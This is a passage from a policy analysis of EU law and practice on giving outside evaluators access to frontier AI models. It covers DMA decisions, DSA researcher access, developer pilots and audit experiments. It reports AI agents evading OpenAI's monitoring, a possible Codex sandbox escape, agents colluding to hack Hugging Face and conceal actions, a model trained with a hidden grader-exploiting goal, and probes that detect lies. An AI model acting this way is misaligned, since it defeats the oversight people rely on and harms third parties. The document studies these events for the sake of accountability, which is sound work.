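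Meta has said that the WhatsApp API is not a key way for chatbots to reach users, according to Kirkwood's *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (2026). OpenAI, however, had counted 50 million people using ChatGPT through WhatsApp. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary and that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission's findings are interim, and it has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

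### The Digital Markets Act decisions of July 2026

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on gatekeepers, so the European Commission does not have to prove an abuse. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two binding decisions that specify how Google must meet those duties, summarised in its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Under the first decision, Google must give rival AI assistants free access to 11 Android features on the same terms as its own assistant, Gemini. With the user's consent, a rival assistant can respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen, carry out tasks in other apps and run in the background. Google must provide most of this access by 1 August 2027.

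One of the 11 features is a set of AI models. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that rival services may call the Gemini Nano models already installed on Android devices, for example to summarise text or recognise speech, and that the models must perform as well for them as for Google's own services. Google had already opened these models to third parties, so only the guarantee of equal treatment is new. The right to call the models gives rival services only black-box access to them.

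Google may require assistants to be certified before they can use the five most sensitive features, such as operating other apps through the screen. Independent certifiers can approve an assistant free of charge, and Google has to accept their decision. But Google writes the scheme's terms and approves the certifiers, as The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) explains. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives Google back discretion that an earlier draft had taken away. The scheme gives independent assessors a formal role, but they examine the assistants that want access to Android, not Google's own models.

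The second decision requires Google to share anonymised data on searches, rankings, clicks and views with competing search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Chatbots with search functions also qualify to receive the data. Recipients may use it only to develop and improve search services, and Google does not have to disclose its algorithms, according to BTW Media.

| | Who gains access | To what | For which purpose |
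|---|---|---|---|
| *Android Auto* (2025) | Enel and other providers of charging apps | The dashboard display | Offering an app to drivers |
| WhatsApp order (June 2026, interim) | Rival general-purpose AI assistants | The WhatsApp business API | Reaching WhatsApp's users |
| Android decision (July 2026) | Rival AI services | 11 operating-system features, including on-device models | Competing with Gemini on Android phones |
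| Search-data decision (July 2026) | Search engines, including chatbots with search functions | Anonymised search data | Improving a search service |

### AI models as essential inputs

In all four cases the beneficiary wanted to reach users or improve a product. A company that builds a legal-research tool on someone else's general-purpose model has a similar interest, and scholars have started to ask when competition law should help it. Zapata Sevilla argues that the law should open general-purpose models to such firms only under a strict standard.

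There is a good economic case for a strict standard. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, so the usual concern that compelled access discourages investment is strong. Several developers also sell access to comparable models, so a company refused by one can often go to another. But *Android Auto* makes it hard to apply one standard to the whole model. A developer that sells API access has built that service for third parties, so under the court's reasoning the indispensability requirement should not apply to it. That requirement would still apply to the weights, which the developer keeps for itself.

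Vuletić has tried to apply essential-facilities reasoning to high-risk AI, the EU AI Act's term for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. This is difficult because a system is high-risk if it can harm people's safety or rights, whereas an input is essential if competitors cannot do without it. A high-risk recruitment tool may have many substitutes, while a harmless file format may have none. The reasoning fits best when one company's system is both high-risk and essential to competitors. Even then, the doctrine was designed to help competitors use the system, which does not meet the needs of people who want to know whether it discriminates.

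### What the new cases offer the evaluator

The non-profit evaluator in the invented case already has API access. If the developer had refused it, *Android Auto* would help the evaluator, because the developer built its API for outsiders. The evaluator's request for activations and fine-tuning is harder to support. The Commission considers that the strict test still applies to an input that a firm developed solely for its own use, a description that fits weights and internal logs fairly well.

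The evaluator might argue that the weights are part of the service, since every API customer uses them indirectly and the Consiglio di Stato refused to separate a closed Android Auto from an open Android. But the court refused because Google had let other companies into Android Auto itself. The evaluator would therefore need to show that the developer has opened its internals to outsiders, and could cite the embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit. This evidence is relevant, but the legal test depends on why the firm developed the asset, and developers do not train a model so that evaluators can read its activations. A developer might also stop admitting evaluators if admitting each one strengthened the next one's legal claim.

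The argument would be stronger against a developer that sold fine-tuning or log probabilities to business customers and withheld them only from evaluators. That would be much more like Google's treatment of Enel. An evaluation company that lost its API access after publishing a critical report could compare itself to the assistants that Meta removed from WhatsApp.

Even then, the evaluator would have to show harm to competition. The authority in the Enel case could point to Google Maps, and the Commission to Meta AI, as competing products. The evaluator could argue only that its reports compete with the developer's own safety reports. *Android Auto* makes this argument somewhat easier, because potential competition is enough and the market needs no precise definition. But relaxing the indispensability requirement doesn't solve the evaluator's main problem, which is that it does not clearly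 compete with anyone.

Security would be a stronger defence for the developer than it was for Google. A leaked copy of a frontier model's weights could harm many people, whereas the Italian authority considered a charging app on a dashboard no riskier than Google Maps. The Consiglio di Stato's use of Google's internal document suggests that courts will look for evidence of the real reason for refusing access. A developer that cited security would struggle to defend its refusal if its emails showed concern about bad publicity.

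#### Terms that forbid safety testing

The evaluator might do better to challenge the conditions on the access it already has. Its planned attempts to draw out harmful behaviour could breach terms of service that forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. If the developer enforced those terms against safety testers, the terms might count as unfair or unreasonable conditions that hinder access, which the Commission gives as an example of an access restriction.

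That route still requires harm to competition, but Article 102 also prohibits a dominant firm from imposing unfair trading conditions on its customers. Lawyers call this an exploitative abuse, and the Commission's guidelines do not cover it in detail. The victim need not be a competitor, so the evaluator could complain as a user of the API. In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), the European Court of Justice indicated that a dominant copyright society could abuse its position by imposing obligations on its members that were not absolutely necessary for its purpose. The evaluator would argue that a total ban on safety testing goes further than security requires, since the developer could exempt testers who register and report their findings to the company first.

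The developer would answer that it cannot tell a tester from an attacker by their prompts, and that customers who dislike its terms can choose a competing model. The second point disputes the developer's dominance, which the evaluator would have to prove. The evaluator could cite *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), in which the court allowed a competition authority to consider breaches of data protection law when judging Facebook's terms. Competition law can therefore take account of interests other than price. But Facebook's users had rights under the General Data Protection Regulation that its terms might violate, and the evaluator has no comparable right to test a model.

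This is the evaluator's most plausible competition claim, although no court has yet accepted it for AI testing. If it succeeded, the developer could no longer close the evaluator's account for trying to break the model's safeguards, but the evaluator would still be limited to an API that returns only text.

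## 2022 to 2026: access for auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, gives outsiders a right to a company's internal data even if they do not compete with it. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission had designated 28 of these services by 31 August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

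Each designated service must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year and take steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' well-being. Article 37 requires an independent audit of how the company meets its duties, and Article 40 gives researchers who study these risks access to data.

| | Auditor (Article 37) | Vetted researcher (Article 40(4)) | Researcher using public data (Article 40(12)) |
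|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The company selects the auditor and must then cooperate | A national authority | The company, under the Commission's supervision |
| What the outsider can see | The data, systems, staff and premises needed for the audit | The non-public data named in the authority's request | Data that is already visible on the service |
| Purpose | Checking compliance with the Act | Studying systemic risks and the measures against them | Studying systemic risks |

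### The yearly audit

The company hires and pays its auditor. Article 37(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the company to give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and to answer oral or written questions. The company must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

Because the company pays the auditor, the Act restricts which firms it may hire. The audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The firm cannot audit the same company under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The company checks these conditions before hiring the firm.

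*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules. The company must give the auditor the necessary personal data, documents and explanations, and access to computer systems, testing environments, staff and subcontractors. It must also help the auditor run tests, but may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The recitals recommend adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) among other methods, and mention chat functions based on large language models. The regulation therefore covers much of what an AI evaluator usually has to negotiate for.

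Auditors measure compliance largely against benchmarks the company has supplied. According to the recitals, an auditor who finds that the company met those benchmarks, but has remarks about the benchmarks themselves, should still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. The company therefore has considerable influence over the result even if it never interferes with the audit.

The auditor has no power to search the company's systems if the company refuses access. The contract between them must include a procedure for settling disputes, and the Commission can fine the company for breaking the Act. Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. A refusal of access should appear in the report, because an auditor who cannot examine something must explain why. But companies may remove confidential information from the public version, so readers may not see the full explanation that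 regulators receive.

### One application for non-public data

A researcher who wants non-public data must persuade a national Digital Services Coordinator that the application meets seven conditions:

- the researcher belongs to a research organisation;
- the researcher is independent of commercial interests;
- the application discloses who funds the research;
- the researcher can keep the data secure and confidential;
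- the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate;
- the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them;
- the researcher will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly amplified candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably provide, and for non-public material such as user reports and internal moderation guidelines.

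They applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The Dutch coordinator could give only a non-binding opinion. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. It refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

The application failed on five of seven points. The team had not proved its members' status or sufficiently explained their commercial independence, their security measures, the data and time frames they needed, or what they would publish. The first point failed partly because their proof of employment was not in one of the Irish authority's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure rather than a funding bid.

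#### What happens after approval

If the Irish coordinator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", which obliges a company to provide the data. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, adopted in July 2025, the coordinator also decides how the researchers receive the data. They might get a copy or have to work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The company or a third party can run this environment.

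TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40 allows such a request only if the company does not have access to the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must propose other data or another means of access, and the coordinator decides. Under the regulation's recitals, commercial considerations are a reason to change how access works, for example by adding security requirements, but not a ground for automatic refusal.

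This procedure gives a company less control than the Data Act does, because the company cannot decide on its own to withhold a trade secret and has to persuade an authority to change the request.

If the company and the coordinator disagree over an amendment, the company can ask the coordinator to join mediation. Mediation is voluntary and time-limited, and its outcome does not bind the coordinator. A company that believes the researcher should receive no data may also need to appeal promptly under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

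Once access begins, the company must supply the documentation needed to understand the data. It may not restrict the researchers' analytical software or impose deletion rules that the coordinator has not included in its request. The coordinator can end access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

#### Few applications and little access

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official told Brandstätter that no researcher had yet obtained access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

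Accounts from September disagree about whether this had changed. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a summary of a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, recorded that coordinators had not approved any applications. One possible explanation is that AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet received data. Either way, the procedure had produced very little access almost a year after the portal opened.

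The delay is partly due to work being concentrated in Ireland, where most of the designated companies have their EU base. Goanta and Iamnitchi add that incomplete applications, including their own, lengthen the queue. Any request for changes by the company, and any mediation, also come after the 80 working days. A researcher who applies when an election campaign starts may therefore receive the data long after the vote.

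Applying also takes researchers a lot of work. Goanta and Iamnitchi found that they needed help from data protection, security and legal staff at their universities, and that teams spread across several institutions may need contracts about who is liable for a leak. According to Bruns's notes, researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each. Large universities can probably manage this more easily than small non-profits, although the Act's recitals allow civil society organisations that do scientific research to qualify.

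The scope of the right is uncertain too. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out that access depends entirely on studying systemic risk, a term scholars are still working out. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies use this gap to offer preselected datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. The Commission interprets "data" more broadly, and its examples include moderation systems, recommendation data and tests of new features before release. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may request data that is not listed.

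During the debate over these rules, companies objected that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers. Bruns's notes record the reply that the same companies regularly sell such data. Goanta and Iamnitchi take the security concern more seriously. They think strict safeguards are appropriate for data that could expose weaknesses in European society, even though their own application failed because of the safeguards.

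### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that is already publicly visible on a designated service. Researchers need this right because studying millions of posts requires automated tools, which the company can block. They need not belong to an institution, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study systemic risks. Companies have had to provide this access since 2023. The company decides on each request, and the 2025 delegated regulation does not cover this kind of access.

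On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the DSA. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to breaches concerning researcher access. They rely on a redacted copy of the decision that a committee of the US House of Representatives published in January 2026.

X had no defined process for assessing applications during the first five months of the duty and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It told the Commission that only three part-time employees worked on requests. The researchers it admitted received the equivalent of a service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

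The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, run an inadequate review process, set quotas too low and unlawfully prohibited independent data collection. It rejected X's demands that researchers have an institutional affiliation or work in the EU. According to the German commentary *Digital Services Act*, published by Netzpolitik, the decision treats processing times of more than two months as undue delay. It also allows eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from the service) without first asking permission.

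The 4.7% acceptance rate for X covers a single month, and the rate varied or depended on who was counting. In notes on another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Approval does not guarantee useful data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requests for public data burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

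Researchers can also enforce this right themselves. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International API access to public data, without quota limits, until 30 June for a study of Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the court recognised an individual right under Article 40(12) and allowed the organisation to sue where it was based. The organisation had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to seek an urgent order.

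On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to fix the breaches. X agreed to process applications faster, provide free API access in "appropriate volumes" and let eligible researchers scrape public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that these promises will last, because the published terms are vague and X might have made them only to avoid daily penalties. Even so, a fine and a court order had forced X to make these commitments after years of complaints had failed to secure them.

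### Public interest instead of market failure

The DSA bases its strictest duties on a service's size and effect on society. A Commission memorandum published by the Council of the EU describes these duties as proportionate to large services' "societal impact" and intended to increase their public accountability. The duties do not depend on the market failure that the Commission's 2020 rule calls for, and a company can be designated without dominating any market.

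Article 40 also reverses part of the test in *Bronner*, because commercial interests can disqualify an applicant instead of supporting its claim. Vetted researchers must publish their results for free, which would make little sense if access were meant to help them compete. An evaluator that sells nothing is therefore a plausible candidate for vetted access.

The DSA keeps a weaker version of the indispensability requirement. If the requested data is available elsewhere, the coordinator must check whether the researcher has a good reason to want it from the company. Poor quality or an unsuitable format in the alternative data can be a good enough reason, although it would not be under *Bronner*.

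An economist could describe the same problem as a market failure, because research into a service's harms benefits the public while the company bears the cost of sharing data and the embarrassment of bad results. Before the Act, information about how platforms' design choices affected society was very scarce, according to *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* (2024). But an applicant only has to connect its research to a systemic risk, not prove that voluntary sharing failed.

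### What ChatGPT's designation opens

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes it as the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The company has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

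The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer a question with or without searching the web. This leaves some doubt about how far the new duties reach. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate search from chat, but that the chat function has not been designated separately. They argue that chat could still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If a regulator applied the duties only to search, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects and cites websites but might struggle to obtain data about ordinary conversations.

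The audits should give results to regulators first and then to the public. The audited period begins four months after designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start, so the first report on ChatGPT is due around the end of 2027. The auditor can demand access to staff and testing environments, but it will assess only compliance with the DSA, not every danger the model might pose.

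If the developer in the invented case were OpenAI, the non-profit evaluator could not easily become that auditor, because OpenAI would choose and pay the firm. The evaluator could instead apply for vetted access from January 2027. It would need to qualify as a research organisation and explain how a model that conceals dangerous behaviour creates a systemic risk, perhaps to public security. The link would be easier to show with evidence from the public version of ChatGPT than with a general theory about advanced AI.

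The evaluator would be most likely to obtain internal test results and deployment logs. The Commission's examples of available data include tests of new features before release and records of users' interactions. Logs contain personal details, but Article 40 gives the company a legal basis for sharing what the coordinator requests. The evaluator could analyse the logs in a secure processing environment.

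Activations are harder to request because they do not exist until someone runs the model. OpenAI could answer that it does not have them, unless it had recorded them during its own tests. Fine-tuning is something done to the model rather than data the company holds. The evaluator might therefore ask for the weights in a secure environment run by OpenAI. Since the company is not allowed to restrict analytical tools, the evaluator could argue that it must be free to run and fine-tune the model there. This is an ambitious reading of a rule written for platform data, and OpenAI would dispute the need for the weights and object to the security risk.

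Under the more limited public-data route, the X decision suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from automatically collecting publicly accessible data. But ChatGPT writes most of its answers for a single user, so it is unclear how many count as public. A right to collect answers might also not include a right to bypass the model's safeguards.

These claims would work only against a designated service. A developer has no duties under Articles 37 and 40, however capable its model is, if it offers the model only through an API or if its chatbot does not qualify as a platform or search engine. The DSA also does not provide for a general inspection of models before release. An evaluator in the EU would have to look to the AI Act for that.

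## 2023 to 2026: the access AI auditors were given and the access they need

None of the laws described above has yet given an outside evaluator access to the internals of a frontier model. Evaluators have had only the access that developers agreed to give them. Their experience shows how much access developers grant voluntarily, and a few experiments measure how much an audit improves when the auditor has more.

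### What developers gave voluntarily

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, a few evaluators could test models before release. Some government institutes had also seen chains of thought and internal documents, but hardly anyone outside the developers could examine a model's internals. Developers often changed a system after an evaluation without letting the evaluators test it again. Some safety reports for new models mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask what those evaluators had seen.

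Governments received the best access to safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test several versions of their safety filters, and gave them details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Access to the models themselves was narrower. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

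Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more.

Developers sometimes offered assurances instead of evidence. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own test results. Such an assurance helps an evaluator interpret its results, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

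Contracts also gave developers influence over what evaluators could publish. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in which the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

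The evaluators found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. An evaluator who could only send prompts to a model would have had little chance of finding the monitoring flaw. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

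OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

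OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation and list its limits: it lasted six days and covered seven questions agreed in advance, the investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms each of these limits but includes details that make some look less severe.

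The team of two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI "dictated the terms" and limited the scope to a single week. The official period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR itself had proposed for such investigations. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

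More seriously, the agreement barred the team from asking how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. These questions matter most for preventing another attack. METR accepts that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

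OpenAI said that its own researchers could not query the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the team with only records of the agents' actions and no way to test how they would act in other circumstances.

The team received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with raw chains of thought. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On its first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. At that stage, the team took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project. On the third visit, with the larger set, the team learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had helped to organise the others.

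The team also needed computing power to make use of this much data. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that no human could have finished in six days. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view. One did not make clear that an agent's attempt to insert malicious code was deceptive. The team checked what it could but had to rely heavily on the AI readers' work.

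OpenAI limited direct quotations from chains of thought to 30, though the private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators were allowed to say whether anything important was missing, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. The redactions therefore seem to have done less damage than the wording of OpenAI's redaction right allowed.

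The investigators' need for future access was a less visible source of pressure. METR writes that its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove much of the reason for such worries, because auditors would no longer need the developer's goodwill to return.

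### Experiments on access and audit quality

The investigation cannot show how much more the team would have learned with better access. To measure that, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, relying mainly on existing technical research. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a system's parts separately and may draw the wrong conclusion from a limited set of prompts. Attacks that use a model's internals can find failures that ordinary prompts miss. Their paper made a strong case for deeper access but did not measure how much each additional kind of access would improve an audit.

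*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test of whether auditors could find a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately given a language model. The goal was to please the automated graders used in AI training, even by exploiting their errors. For example, the model had learned that graders supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate even when it was unwanted. Four teams that did not know the goal investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all found the goal. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

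This is good evidence that deeper access can determine whether an audit succeeds, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Only one team used the API, so skill or luck may also have affected the outcome.

#### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the effects of access, data and compute on an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out the audit. They varied how far into the model the probe could read, layer by layer from the output inwards (access), the number of queries or transcripts available (data), and the size of the probe (compute). They tested every combination to see whether more of one resource made up for less of another.

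Their first task was a traditional fairness audit. A probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers from each. More answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough of them has little need for access to the model's internals.

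The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by returning the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar query for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 means the probe always ranks the two correctly.

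With only the model's final predictions, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute they had. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained information about the original query that was missing from later layers. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

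In this test, asking more questions could not expose a developer who substituted plausible answers. This matters for any audit through an API that the developer controls.

#### Catching language models that lie

The third task used four language models with publicly available weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the numbers give the size in billions of parameters. Each model had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive the user and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

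The average AUROC scores were:

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

(The 0.73 follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 between 100 and 3,000 transcripts.) A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. The best result needed both hidden-layer access and the larger set of transcripts. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

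The results also differed between models. Probes given only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. With Mistral, a large amount of data could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore give auditors too little access to another.

Even a detector with a score of 0.98 could raise far more false alarms than correct ones if lies were rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 replies are lies. The detector might catch 93 of them but also wrongly flag 7% of the honest replies, which is about 7,000 false alarms.

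Goyal and colleagues found a larger problem when they tested the probes on three kinds of lies that were not in their training data. A model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose, picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, or claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the maximum data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance.

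Once the probe had access to hidden layers, additional data usually made this slightly worse. For changed answers, deeper access did too. This may be because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which were missing when a model lied for another reason. An auditor with white-box access could be confidently wrong in the same way. Access gives the auditor more evidence, but someone still has to check that the method works on the behaviour that matters.

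Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers could trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues, however, write that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outputs even with full information about the training data. The experiments support both positions, depending on the task. Data and compute can replace most of the access in a fairness audit, but not in an audit that has to catch substituted answers.

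#### When the data is incomplete or artificial

The experiments address the quantity of data, but its quality can also determine an audit's outcome. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of systems that predict repeat offending and healthcare coverage. They compared access to aggregate statistics, to individual records with the system's outputs, and to individual records without those outputs. The auditors had the simple task of measuring differences between groups.

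Reducing the data to a minimum or replacing real records with synthetic ones, which software generates to resemble the originals, could greatly increase errors in an audit. An auditor might miss real discrimination or find discrimination that does not exist. Developers and regulators often favour these measures because they protect privacy. The study suggests testing an altered dataset against the original before an auditor relies on it, or letting the auditor use the original in a secure environment.

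### What the experiments leave open about frontier models

Goyal and colleagues used models with five inputs and three hidden layers in their first two tasks. The language models were far larger, but they were open models answering benchmark questions. No experiment here compares different levels of outside access to a closed frontier model.

That comparison would be hard to make because the researchers must know the correct answer in advance. They can label a lie they instructed a model to tell, but if a frontier model deceives its testers without being instructed to, perhaps nobody will know which replies to label. Researchers can plant a hidden goal, as Anthropic did, but a planted goal may leave different traces from one that develops unnoticed during training.

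The scores could be too high, because the trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor could not know beforehand which run would be best. They could also be too low, because another method might extract more from the same access than these probes did. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, weights or training data.

In the invented case, the evidence supports the non-profit evaluator's request for activations better than its request for fine-tuning. It also suggests asking first for the hidden layer nearest the output. This may or may not satisfy a legal test of necessity, but it shows that an auditor can often justify a specific request better than a demand for everything.

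### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that developers and evaluators could name in a contract, with each level including everything in the one before it. They designed the levels to match the standards in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly.

| | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
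|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Black-box queries, raw chains of thought, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, and the ability to switch off filters | System prompt, risky subjects in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
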